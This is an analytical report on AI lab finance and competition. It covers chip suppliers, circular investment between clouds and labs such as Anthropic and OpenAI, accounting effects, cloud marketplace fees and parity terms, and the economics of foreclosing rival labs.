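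22V Research expects Nvidia's share of Anthropic's computing to peak in 2027 and Broadcom's to pass 70% by the end of the decade. If that forecast is right, Anthropic will depend much less on Nvidia, but it will rely on Broadcom almost as heavily as the whole market now relies on Nvidia. It would still be better off than a lab that could use only one kind of chip, because it could move some of its work to other chips if Broadcom raised its prices.

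Few labs spend enough on computing to make supporting a second kind of chip worthwhile. Suppose that support costs $50 million a year and the second chip is 10% cheaper for the same work. A lab would break even by moving $500 million of annual spending to the new chip. Anthropic spends many times that, but most challengers do not, so staying with Nvidia often makes sense for them. If coding agents cut the cost of support to $5 million, the threshold would fall to $50 million, and many more labs could afford to switch.

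## Investments that come back as sales

Amazon, Google, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all own shares in Anthropic and make money from accelerators that it uses or has ordered. Some of the cash they paid for those shares will return to them when Anthropic pays for computing. Analysts call it circular financing when a supplier invests in a customer that then spends much of the money on the supplier's products. Cen and colleagues write that some loops between AI companies are a sign of a self-sustaining industry, while others may only inflate the companies' market value.

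### How the loop works

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab spends $8 billion of it on computing from the same company, and that computing costs the company $4 billion to provide.

| Step | What happens | Cloud's cash position | Revenue the cloud has recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cloud buys $10bn of new shares in the lab | −$10bn | None |
| 2 | The lab pays the cloud $8bn for computing | −$2bn | $8bn |
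| 3 | The cloud pays $4bn for the chips, power and staff | −$6bn | $8bn |

The cloud has paid out $6 billion more than it received. It has also recorded $8 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit, and it owns shares that cost $10 billion. The lab has the computing it needed and $2 billion in cash. In general:

net outlay = investment − (lab's spending with the investor × investor's profit margin)

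The cloud provider breaks even if its shares turn out to be worth $6 billion, while a pension fund that bought the same shares at the same price would need them to be worth $10 billion. A supplier can therefore afford to pay more for a lab's shares than a purely financial investor can, and the higher its margin, the more it can pay. At a margin of 75%, the net outlay in the example would be $4 billion.

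The cloud provider's income statement looks much better than its cash balance. The $8 billion the lab spends on computing counts as revenue, while the $10 billion investment is recorded as an asset and becomes a cost only if the shares lose value. The revenue is real, since the lab did buy and use the computing, but sales growth alone doesn't show that the cloud provider supplied the money.

The shares cost the cloud provider $6 billion only if the lab would otherwise have bought its computing from another company. If the lab would have spent the $8 billion with this provider anyway, the provider would have earned the $4 billion profit without investing, so the shares cost it $10 billion.

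### What the real deals require

FTC staff found that the early partnerships required labs to spend a large portion of a cloud company's investment on that company's services. Staff called this circular spending and said it was one way for the cloud company to limit its potential losses. One of the companies had said publicly that separate teams handled the investment and the cloud contract, but staff read internal documents suggesting that more than one company saw the two as linked.

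At that time, the labs' spending commitments were nearly equal to the investments they received. Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic came with a commitment from Anthropic to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, and Google's $2.55 billion investment came with a commitment to spend at least $3 billion with Google. The labs' commitments have since grown much faster than the investments.

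| Investor and lab | Paid into the lab | Lab's spending contract with the investor | Investment as part of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic | About $18bn | At least $110bn | 16% |
| Google, Anthropic | About $33bn | At least $121.3bn | 27% |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | $1bn to $6bn | At least $44.9bn | 2% to 13% |
| Microsoft, OpenAI | $11.9bn | $250bn | 5% |
| Amazon, OpenAI | $50bn | $138bn | 36% |

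Most of the money for these contracts will have to come from the labs' customers or from other investors. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which became public through the press, show $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, close to half of which were payments to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more in one year than Microsoft has invested in it in total, and most of the money Microsoft receives through this loop came to OpenAI from others.

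Nvidia's investments in AI labs usually come back as sales through a third company, because the labs rent most of their Nvidia chips from cloud providers. In November 2025, for example, Nvidia and Microsoft together promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, which buys accelerators from Nvidia. Nvidia's 2025 letter of intent with OpenAI tied investment to sales more directly, since Nvidia would have invested in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems.

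### AMD's warrants and share purchases

AMD's deal with OpenAI runs in the opposite direction, with the supplier giving the customer a claim on its own shares. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes a warrant for 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, issued as a "material inducement" for OpenAI to buy AMD's chips. OpenAI earns the first part when AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 series, and the whole amount only if purchases reach six gigawatts. Chips that another company buys on OpenAI's behalf can count. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last being $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions by October 2030. OpenAI is bound to buy only the first gigawatt.

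If OpenAI met every condition, it could pay $1.6 million for shares worth $96 billion at $600 each. That averages $16 billion per gigawatt. AMD executives say the chips and equipment can cost "double-digit billions" per gigawatt, according to ARY News' *AMD to sell Anthropic tens of billions in AI servers*. The warrant covers roughly a tenth of AMD. OpenAI could sell the shares to pay for chips, so AMD's other shareholders would in effect bear part of the cost. They would probably not complain, because the price targets mean they would already have made a lot of money.

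AMD is buying shares in Anthropic rather than giving shares away. It announced in July 2026 that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which would install up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips, starting in the first half of 2027. If a gigawatt of chips costs at least $10 billion, the full investment would be at most a quarter of the sales from two gigawatts. AMD originally tied its payments to the installation of the chips, but it paid half of the money at Anthropic's IPO, before the first large systems were due. AMD is also a customer of Anthropic, having agreed to use Claude widely in its engineering teams.

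### Broadcom's loans and guarantees

Broadcom supplies Anthropic's computing equipment, owns about $1 billion of its shares and has agreed to accept notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash for up to $42 billion of rent. Tom's Hardware cites a Mizuho estimate that Broadcom would make $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027.

Broadcom has also promised to cover other lenders' losses. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes AI XPV Platform, a separate company that investors set up to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. It can borrow $34.5 billion, drawn in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt.

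The debt has a senior part of $30 billion and a junior part of $4.5 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange to sell the equipment. The senior lenders are repaid first, and Broadcom covers any shortfall up to $29 billion. The junior lenders have no such protection.

If Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, the senior lenders would get all the sale proceeds and another $15 billion from Broadcom, and the junior lenders would lose everything. The senior lenders would lose money only if the equipment sold for less than $1 billion.

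Most of the senior debt pays 5.75% interest and the junior debt pays 8.5%. If Broadcom's promise accounted for the whole difference, it would save Anthropic's side about $660 million a year on $24 billion of debt. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit, because the senior lenders are paid first and would accept a lower rate anyway.

Google has made similar promises for data centres. Fluidstack, a specialist cloud company, will rent five data-centre sites for Anthropic's use, and the companies building them have borrowed about $15.2 billion. Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. TeraWulf, the developer of one of the sites, gave Google rights to buy its shares in return. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet has promised a total of $98.5 billion in guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment.

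### How rising valuations become profits

Shares in a private company have no daily market price, so an investor usually keeps them in its accounts at the last known price and updates the figure when somebody pays a different price. If a cloud company pays $1 billion for a tenth of a lab, and the lab later sells a few new shares at five times the price, the cloud company records a gain of $4 billion, although it has sold none of its stake.

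Much of Amazon's profit in the first half of 2026 came from its stake in Anthropic. Amazon (2026) reported $16.8 billion of gains from Anthropic in the first quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* that $12.3 billion of that came from revaluing Amazon's holdings after a new funding round. In the second quarter, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of other income, mostly from Anthropic, which was almost twice its operating profit of $27.5 billion.

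Those quarterly totals add up to more than the $62.9 billion of gains that Amazon recorded on private investments over nine months. The smaller figure probably covers only the repricing of shares, which came to $12.3 billion in the first quarter and $50.5 billion in the second. The difference would then come mainly from convertible notes that Amazon exchanged for shares.

Amazon had no comparable gain in the third quarter. Its operating profit rose to $28.1 billion from $17.4 billion a year earlier, but its net profit fell slightly because the 2025 figure had included a $9.5 billion gain from Anthropic.

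Alphabet recorded $99 billion of gains on its shareholdings in the second quarter of 2026, which added $77.1 billion to its profit after tax. Fortune (2026) could not split the gain between Anthropic and SpaceX, but a day later Fortune reported that most of it came from SpaceX, which had just listed its shares. Lichtenberg puts Alphabet's unrealised gain on its private stake at $117 billion, close to the $114 billion that Google had made on Anthropic at the IPO price. The $117 billion may include gains on other private companies.

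These gains can reverse. Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The fall in SpaceX's share price alone must have cost it at least about $6.5 billion.

The accounting expert Robert Willens told Fortune (2026) in April he found it interesting that the investors could influence the value of their own asset by doing business with the lab. A cloud company that buys new shares at a high price can use that price to revalue its old ones. Anthropic's IPO has weakened this objection, because public investors also paid $83. But they bought only about 8% of the company, and their price now determines the value of the rest.

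### The matching losses at the lab

Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). An accounting charge on its financing agreements made up $94 billion of the loss.

The charge exists because Anthropic promised Amazon shares at a fixed low price. A $1 million note from 2023 converts into about 478,000 shares. If the share price rises from $60 to $80, the shares Anthropic owes on that note become worth $9.6 million more, and Anthropic records the increase as a loss. No cash leaves the company, and the charge grows when investors think the business is doing well.

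Cape Fear Advisors describes this as "the investor's gain is the issuer's charge." That is right in principle, but the two companies don't record the same amounts at the same time. In the third quarter, Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion, mostly from the rising value of its notes, while Amazon reported no large gain. If Anthropic keeps accounting for Amazon's remaining notes this way, each $1 rise in its share price will add about $1.5 billion to its reported losses.

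OpenAI's accounts have a similar gap, with an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 and a net loss of $60.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors attributes the difference to the revaluation of securities OpenAI had issued. For both labs, the operating result is a much better guide to whether they can pay their suppliers.

### Why the loops worry people

The first concern is that the suppliers' sales overstate demand for AI. If labs can place large orders only because suppliers keep investing in them, part of the revenue growth at the cloud and chip companies is their own money coming back. That growth may raise their share prices, which makes it easier for them to invest again. They also build data centres to meet the orders, and those would have no tenants if the investment stopped.

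A failing lab would also cause several losses at once. In the earlier example, a cloud whose lab went bankrupt would lose $6 billion overall on the investment. If it had also spent $20 billion on data centres for the lab's future orders, and could recover only half of that from other customers, it would lose another $10 billion. The loop limits the loss on the shares, but building data centres to serve the contract can cause a larger loss.

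Some of those losses would fall on companies that have never invested in the lab. If Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom would owe money to the lenders that financed Anthropic's TPUs, and Google might have to pay rent on Fluidstack's data centres. Amazon would lose sales as well as the value of its Anthropic shares. OpenAI buys from several of the same suppliers, so one lab's failure could make it harder for the other to get credit or computing.

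The usual historical comparison is with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to new phone and internet companies, which spent it on the lenders' equipment. In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one of them, Winstar. Such loans produced sales immediately, but the customers could repay them only if enough people signed up for their services. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, as did many similar companies, and the lenders lost both their customers and their loans. Lucent's annual revenue fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002. Used equipment from bankrupt companies also competed with the makers' new equipment.

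### Whether the labs' customers pay the bill

The strongest reply to the comparison is that people use and pay for the labs' models, whereas much of the telecoms capacity sat idle. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic's customers paid enough to cover its $9.9 billion computing bill with $7.1 billion left over. The company's operating margin was 15%, according to Nolan, excluding stock-based pay and donations linked to its employees' giving.

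OpenAI's figures are much less reassuring. In 2025 its revenue covered only 38% of its costs. By October 2026 its revenue had grown to an annual rate of nearly $50 billion, or about $12.5 billion a quarter. But Microsoft alone received $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter, about 80% of a quarter's revenue at that rate, and OpenAI also had to pay Amazon, Oracle, its staff and others. Some of the $10 billion may be Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales instead of payment for computing, but either way OpenAI still seems to need investors' money to pay its suppliers. Amazon and Nvidia, which both supply OpenAI, provided $80 billion of the $122 billion it raised in 2026.

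Most of the labs' own revenue comes from customers other than their largest investors. Microsoft and SoftBank, two of OpenAI's largest investors, accounted for about 9% of its revenue in 2025.

Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses are also growing for reasons other than Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud revenue was about $13 billion higher than a year earlier, and Google's was about $15.6 billion higher. Anthropic would account for only about a third of that growth even if it had paid its entire computing bill to those two companies and had paid them nothing the year before. OpenAI's spending with Amazon could account for some of the rest, but neither company has published the figure. Amazon also says Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, as they had a year earlier.

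Growth shows some signs of slowing. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, compared with 144% in the quarter before, and price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million. Growth of 47% in three months is still very fast, but Anthropic's contracts assume several more years of expansion, and we can't tell from current usage whether that will happen.

### Whether the hardware could be resold

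The suppliers' second reply is that they could rent a failed lab's computing capacity to someone else. That would probably be true today. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.3 million a year, and that "customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Anthropic pays more for short-term capacity than for long-term capacity, which also suggests that little is spare.

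Some lenders put $4.5 billion into Anthropic's TPUs without Broadcom's guarantee, so they were prepared to rely on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the equipment. But they asked for 8.5% interest, and the guarantee covers 87% of the debt. TPUs are harder to resell than Nvidia's chips, because a new user needs software written for them. At Lake Mariner, one of the Fluidstack sites, lenders wanted 7.75% even with Google's support. Epoch AI thinks they were worried about construction delays and the limits on that support.

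In the meantime, suppliers have to pay for the hardware. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. Its operations and investments together used $42.4 billion more cash than they generated in the twelve months to September, after a surplus of $14.8 billion the year before. Amazon can afford this because its cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter. A smaller cloud company that had borrowed to buy the same chips would have much less time to find new customers.

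### Whether equity makes the loops safer

Defenders of the deals also point out that most involve shares, whereas the telecom equipment makers made loans. A shareholder can't demand its money back or force a lab into bankruptcy. If OpenAI's value halved, Microsoft's shares would be worth much less, but OpenAI would owe Microsoft nothing extra.

This is a good answer to concerns about the shares, but it doesn't apply to the newer deals, which look much more like the telecom loans. Broadcom accepts notes from its customer and guarantees that customer's equipment leases. SoftBank borrowed to buy some of its OpenAI shares. The labs' minimum spending contracts also work like debts, because Anthropic has to pay them however badly its business is doing.

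Epoch AI concludes from the Broadcom deal that labs should be able to raise far more now, because investors arranged much of the finance before Anthropic's revenue took off. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to use the same method for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2028, for OpenAI and Anthropic among others. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that could mean several hundred billion dollars of debt. A supplier's guarantee makes this kind of lending possible, but a supplier that loses the customer would lose money on the loans at the same time.

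Anthropic is unlikely to trigger those guarantees soon. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the next year's commitments twice over even without the money from the IPO, most of which came from public investors. There is no public record of a similar reserve at OpenAI, which was still trying to raise money privately at the start of December.

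## Selling models through the investors' clouds

Many of Anthropic's customers buy Claude through an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from the prospectus.

### How a company buys a model from its cloud provider

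A cloud marketplace lets a customer use models from several labs through one cloud account. Amazon's is called Bedrock and Google's is Vertex AI. The delivery company DoorDash uses Bedrock to access the models behind its voice assistant. Microsoft sells Claude through a service called Foundry, according to Sacra, an investor research firm.

Such a company turns on Claude in its cloud account and connects its software to the model. Its cloud bill then includes a charge based on how much text the software sends to Claude and how much Claude returns. Amazon collects the money on Anthropic's behalf, but Anthropic sets the price and may have its own contract with the customer.

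A cloud marketplace can host a model or just sell access to it. Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock in its own data centres, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI's models. But when Claude arrived on Microsoft's cloud in November 2025, Anthropic ran the model and Microsoft handled only access and billing.

A cloud company that hosts a lab's model can earn money twice on each sale, because it keeps its fee and the lab pays it for the computing. FTC staff found that labs could count this computing towards their minimum spending commitments, which gives a lab with a large minimum another reason to sell this way.

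Customers like marketplaces partly because buying through them avoids paperwork. A bank that uses Amazon's cloud has already approved Amazon's security and signed its contract, while a new supplier might need months of checks. Customers can also compare models from several labs in one place. If they have committed to spending a certain amount with their cloud provider, they can often count model purchases towards it. Microsoft advertised "the same models as OpenAI" along with Azure's private networking, choice of region and content filters.

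### Sales and fees

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports Anthropic's total revenue for each year since 2023, so the percentages can be converted into dollars.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Through cloud marketplaces | In dollars | Fees to the cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41m | 11% | About $5m | Unclear |
| 2024 | $386m | 32% | About $124m | Unclear |
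| 2025 | $4.59bn | 47% | $2.16bn | About $351m |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2bn | 44% | About $14.6bn | Up by $2.7bn in the first half |

The 2024 and 2025 percentages come from 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting on Anthropic's confidential draft. The 2025 figure counts only Amazon and Google.

The marketplaces' share may now be falling. 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026) puts the three cloud companies' share at 48%, citing the October filing. If that figure covers the first half of 2026, the share in the third quarter was about 40%, so direct sales were growing faster.

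Amazon's and Google's clouds account for a larger share of Anthropic's usage-based revenue than of its total revenue. Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion from usage in 2025 and $789 million from subscriptions, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症”* (2026). If Anthropic sold all the subscriptions directly, Amazon and Google handled about 57% of its usage revenue.

The 2025 fees came to about 16 cents per dollar of marketplace sales. Bloomberg, which Lichtenberg cites, reported that fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If the 48% applies, marketplace sales in those six months were about $7.8 billion, so Anthropic would have paid at least 35 cents per dollar. Either the cloud companies now take a much larger cut, or the 2026 figure includes other payments. Those could include a share of Anthropic's direct sales, which press reports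 had described as part of the early partnerships.

Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue and records the cloud provider's fee as a marketing cost. On a $100 sale with a $16 fee, it reports $100 of revenue, while a company that counted only what it received would report $84 and the same profit. OpenAI told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it follows accounting rules, which allow the full amount because it sets the price and provides the service.

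OpenAI's complaint applies more to 2026 than to 2025. Deducting the fees would lower 2025 revenue by only 8% and the marketplaces' share from 47% to 43%, but it would lower revenue for the first half of 2026 by at least 17%.

OpenAI hasn't published an equivalent series. The nearest figure is the share of its 2025 revenue that came from Microsoft and SoftBank, which was 9%, or about $1.2 billion. This counts only what the two investors paid OpenAI, for whatever reason, so it doesn't measure how many customers buy GPT models through Azure.

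### Parity terms

A lab could try to avoid the fee by making its direct service better or cheaper than the marketplace version. Parity terms limit this by requiring the lab to offer the cloud company its models as early, and on terms as good, as it offers them elsewhere.

FTC staff quoted a cloud company's internal description of what it had asked of an AI lab. Its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as the lab's own customers. It also wanted equal features, customer support, terms of service and regional availability, and it wanted the lab to promote both versions. The lab would set the price, but it would have to be the same on the cloud as from the lab. The company also wanted the lab's salespeople to be paid as much for selling the model through the cloud as for selling it directly.

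The public report doesn't show how many of these requests the lab accepted. But staff found that at least one partnership required the lab to keep its models on the cloud service at parity with those in its own API. Some partnerships also required parity with other cloud companies, and the terms varied.

Price parity matters most for competition. Suppose a lab charges $100 directly and the cloud company keeps 16% of marketplace sales. Without parity, the lab could charge $119 in the marketplace and keep about $100 on either sale. Some customers would see the difference and buy directly. With parity, the price is the same either way, so customers have no reason to avoid the fee.

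A higher fee can then raise the price for everyone, including customers who never use the marketplace. If half of the lab's sales go through the marketplace at a 16% fee, it keeps an average of $92 per $100 sale. If the fee rises to 30%, it keeps $85 and has to charge about $108 on all sales to get back to $92.

The cloud company also has a reasonable argument for parity. Its sales staff might spend months persuading a bank to use Claude, only for the bank to buy it directly from Anthropic at a discount. Without protection against this, the cloud company would put less effort into selling the model.

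Launch parity could also slow down a lab that sells through several clouds. If each cloud company insists on getting a new model on the first day, the lab can't release it anywhere until it runs well on all their clouds, including on any custom chips they use. Anthropic has signed new contracts with Amazon and Google since the FTC's study, so these terms may have changed.

### What the cloud company learns

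A cloud company learns some things about a lab simply by billing its customers. It learns the rest because the lab shares it.

| Information | How the cloud company gets it |
|---|---|
| Which of its own customers use the model, how much, and at what price | It sends the bills |
| The lab's direct sales and customer numbers | The lab reports them, in at least one case because the contract requires it |
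| How the lab designs, trains and tests models | Model-sharing agreements, meetings and exchanges of staff |
| The lab's future need for computing | Joint planning of chips and data centres |
| Text that the lab's models produce | Direct access, in at least one case |

The second row is sensitive because Amazon would normally know how much Claude it sells on Bedrock but not how much Google sells on Vertex AI. FTC staff noted that a cloud company with access to its partner's marketplace revenue on a rival cloud would have information it could not otherwise get. Anthropic's stock market listing has reduced this advantage because anyone can now read its quarterly results, but those results don't identify individual customers or show their discounts.

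The technical information may be worth more. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and one participant called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on knowledge about intellectual property and technology. Early in one partnership, the cloud company listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two might share. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, and a company building its own model would otherwise have to pay for the experiments behind those insights itself.

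Some cloud companies intended to use their partnerships in this way. At least one saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. Another wrote that it would learn the "art" of refining models faster by working with a lab than by waiting for its own model to mature. A third view was that spending on both the lab and an internal model would be wasteful. If executives had acted on that view, the partnership would have removed a competitor, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google all train models today.

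Anthropic acknowledges the conflict of interest in its prospectus. Besides the general warning about partners that are also competitors, it says the arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". According to 龙, the draft added that this could influence how they allocate computing and how hard they promote Claude. Anthropic also warns that the cloud companies may put other customers first, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon, for example, owns shares in OpenAI.

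### Safeguards and the evidence of misuse

The best-known safeguards protect the customer's data. In 2025, Amazon promised Bedrock users that it would not train its models on their requests or pass those requests to the company that made the model, and Microsoft made similar promises about OpenAI's models on Azure. These promises do not cover the lab's prices, sales figures or training methods, whose protection depends on the lab's contract with the cloud company.

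Even a strict contract would be hard to enforce. A lab could probably prove that a cloud company had copied its code, but it would struggle to prove that a manager who had seen Claude's sales figures used them to decide what Nova should be good at. One company said publicly that it had separate teams for investment and cloud contracts, but that wouldn't prevent such use unless the people who build competing models were also kept from seeing the figures.

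According to the FTC report, at least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, which it wrote could "accelerate our development efforts". This is the most specific evidence of how a cloud company meant to use its access. Training on a stronger model's answers is a common, inexpensive way to improve a weaker one, and labs usually forbid customers from doing it.

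This may not have been misuse, because staff described the plan among the data exchanges that the partnerships permitted. The lab may have agreed to it in return for money or computing. Staff did not say whether the company went ahead. Several partnerships also gave the cloud company rights to test or commercialise the lab's technology, as Microsoft's licence from OpenAI does, and a lab that sells such rights has no grounds to complain when the buyer uses them.

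FTC staff wrote only about what cloud companies "may be able to" do with the information. Anthropic's warnings describe risks, and companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions. Neither document shows that a cloud company has misused a lab's secrets. But such misuse would leave little trace, and the lab would have good reasons not to accuse a company that supplies its computing.

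### Reach and dependence

Anthropic argues in its draft filing that the cloud companies' sales forces let it reach more customers than any one organisation could easily reach alone. This is plausible for a company with about 5,300 employees, and would have been more plausible in 2024, when Anthropic earned less than a tenth of its 2025 revenue. FTC staff found that labs wanted access to the clouds' business customers, and that at least one planned to prioritise the clouds' marketplaces over its own service.

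Whether the fee is worth paying depends on how many marketplace customers would have bought directly. If it costs the lab $40 to serve a $100 sale and the fee is 16%, the lab earns $44 from each customer the cloud company brings in and $16 less than it otherwise would from each one who would have bought directly. The lab gains as long as fewer than 73% of marketplace customers would have bought directly. At a 35% fee, the limit falls to 42%. A new lab with no sales staff would easily stay under either limit, but a lab as famous as Anthropic is now might gain only at the 16% fee.

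Some customer payments to the lab also pass through the cloud companies. Customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic told investors that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow even where it has a contract with the customer. The risk is less serious now that the company is larger and has more than $100 billion in cash.

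A seller with its own model has less incentive to steer customers towards it than it might seem. Suppose Amazon makes $16 in fees on a $100 sale of Claude, and another $20 of profit on the computing. If running its own model, Nova, for the same customer costs Amazon $20, it would have to charge $56 for Nova to earn as much. Amazon's shares in Anthropic make selling Claude more attractive still. Amazon would therefore earn less by steering customers towards a much cheaper model of its own, though it might do so anyway if it expected to raise the price later or feared losing Claude.

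Cloud companies also need the leading models. One told the FTC that it was important to have "the most capable models in the world" on its platform, and another that its association with a lab had attracted customers. If Amazon treated Claude badly, a customer could buy the same model from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself. The customer would need another security review and might lose a discount, but its software would need few changes. OpenAI had much less of this protection while Microsoft was the only cloud company that could sell its models.

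## Whether an investor could shut out rival labs

A cloud company that turns away an AI lab loses that lab's business, but it might accept the loss if the lab competes with another one it partly owns. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier tries to weaken a rival by refusing to supply something it needs or by supplying it on worse terms. A cloud company could do this with computing capacity or with the marketplace through which a lab reaches customers.

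Competition authorities usually ask whether the supplier can hurt the rival and whether it would profit from doing so. Both conditions have to hold. Refusing to sell to the rival does little damage if it can easily buy elsewhere, and the supplier has no reason to refuse if it would earn more from the rival's orders than from the rival's absence.

### How concentrated each layer is

A supplier's ability to hurt a lab depends on how many other suppliers the lab could use. Akimitsu collected market shares for each layer as of July 2026 and, where possible, calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The American threshold for high concentration on this index is 1,800.

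| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by number released | Not given | About 490 |
| Frontier models, by use | 19%, one provider | 1,149 |
| Cloud services | 63%, three firms | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74%, three firms | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57%, one firm | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 |
| Most advanced lithography | 100%, ASML | About 10,000 |
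| Accelerators | 86%, Nvidia | Not given |
| Most advanced processors | 92%, made in Taiwan | Not given |

Nvidia's share of accelerators alone would produce a concentration index of about 7,400. At least on these figures, a chip company therefore has far more power to hold back supplies than a cloud company does.

The cloud figure of 1,410 is less reassuring than it looks, because the market in which labs buy computing capacity may be more or less concentrated than that. The figure is based on 2025 revenue from all cloud services, including storage and ordinary business software, and Akimitsu labels it a proxy for computing capacity. A lab that needs a gigawatt can choose from perhaps ten suppliers, far fewer than the hundreds that can host a company's website. But some of the labs' biggest suppliers, such as SpaceXAI and Oracle, have little or none of the general cloud market.

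The two figures for models also have problems. The index of 490 is based on the number of models each developer released in 2025, so a model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as Claude. The usage index comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese developers accounted for about 66% of its traffic in July 2026, so its users are probably not typical of the businesses that buy from OpenAI and Anthropic.

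An index for one layer also can't show whether its companies share a supplier. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that customers may have several models to choose from that all depend on the same cloud or chip company. Ten labs of equal size would have an index of 1,000. If they all rented their computing from two clouds, half from each, the index for that computing would be 5,000.

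### What a map of documented ties adds

The supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues covers those links between layers. They started with 36 model providers and searched the web for news of each one's partnerships and deals, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded or worked with whom from more than 13,000 documents. After they dropped organisations that rarely appeared, the map had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties.

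The concentration figures are based only on the 3,677 established ties between companies. The best-connected tenth of these companies held about 80% of the ties. Chips and computing were more concentrated than models, with an index of 540 against 360 on the usual scale. In computing, Nvidia had ties to 165 companies outside its own cluster, while AMD, in second place, had ties to 48.

These numbers are much lower than Akimitsu's because Cen and colleagues count documented ties, not revenue, so a small pilot project can count as much as a $100 billion cloud contract. A relationship that makes the news every month also counts many times. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months, which partly reflects how much journalists write about them. Because the searches started from 36 model providers and spread attention across them, the map might also show models as less concentrated than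 computing even if they weren't.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures conflict. The share held by the top tenth of companies rose between 2022 and 2026. The number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration index also rose, which points to less concentration. An influx of small companies with one or two ties each would explain both increases.

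The map is more useful for finding out who depends on whom than for measuring market power. The individual records seem accurate, because the team checked 50 at random and confirmed 45 in full. It could not check the sources for four others.

### What refusing a rival would cost

Suppose a rival lab wants to spend $10 billion with a cloud company over a year, and the cloud company would make a 40% margin on the order. Refusing it costs the cloud company $4 billion. If it owns 14.6% of a competing lab, as Amazon does of Anthropic, it receives 14.6 cents of every extra dollar that its partner earns. The partner's profit therefore has to rise by:

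$4bn ÷ 0.146 = $27.4bn

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter of 2026 as 11% and Nolan as 15%, so its annualized profit was about $7 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing that quarter, and at that ratio $10 billion of computing supports about $17 billion of sales. Even if the partner took over all of those sales and served them at no cost to itself, it would fall well short of an extra $27 billion.

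The partner would need more computing to serve its new customers, though, and might buy it from its investor. If it won all $17.2 billion of sales and bought all $10 billion of extra computing from the cloud company, the cloud company would recover its $4 billion margin. It would also have a claim on 14.6% of the remaining $7.2 billion, or about $1.1 billion. The gain shrinks in proportion if the partner wins only some of the sales:

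cloud company's gain = share of sales won × ($4bn + stake × $7.2bn)

Refusal becomes profitable once this gain exceeds $4 billion. The next table shows how many of the refused lab's sales the partner would have to win at different levels of ownership.

| Cloud company's share of the partner lab | Sales the partner must win |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 14.6% (Amazon in Anthropic) | 79% |
| 23.6% (Amazon, if all its notes convert) | 70% |
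| 100% | 36% |

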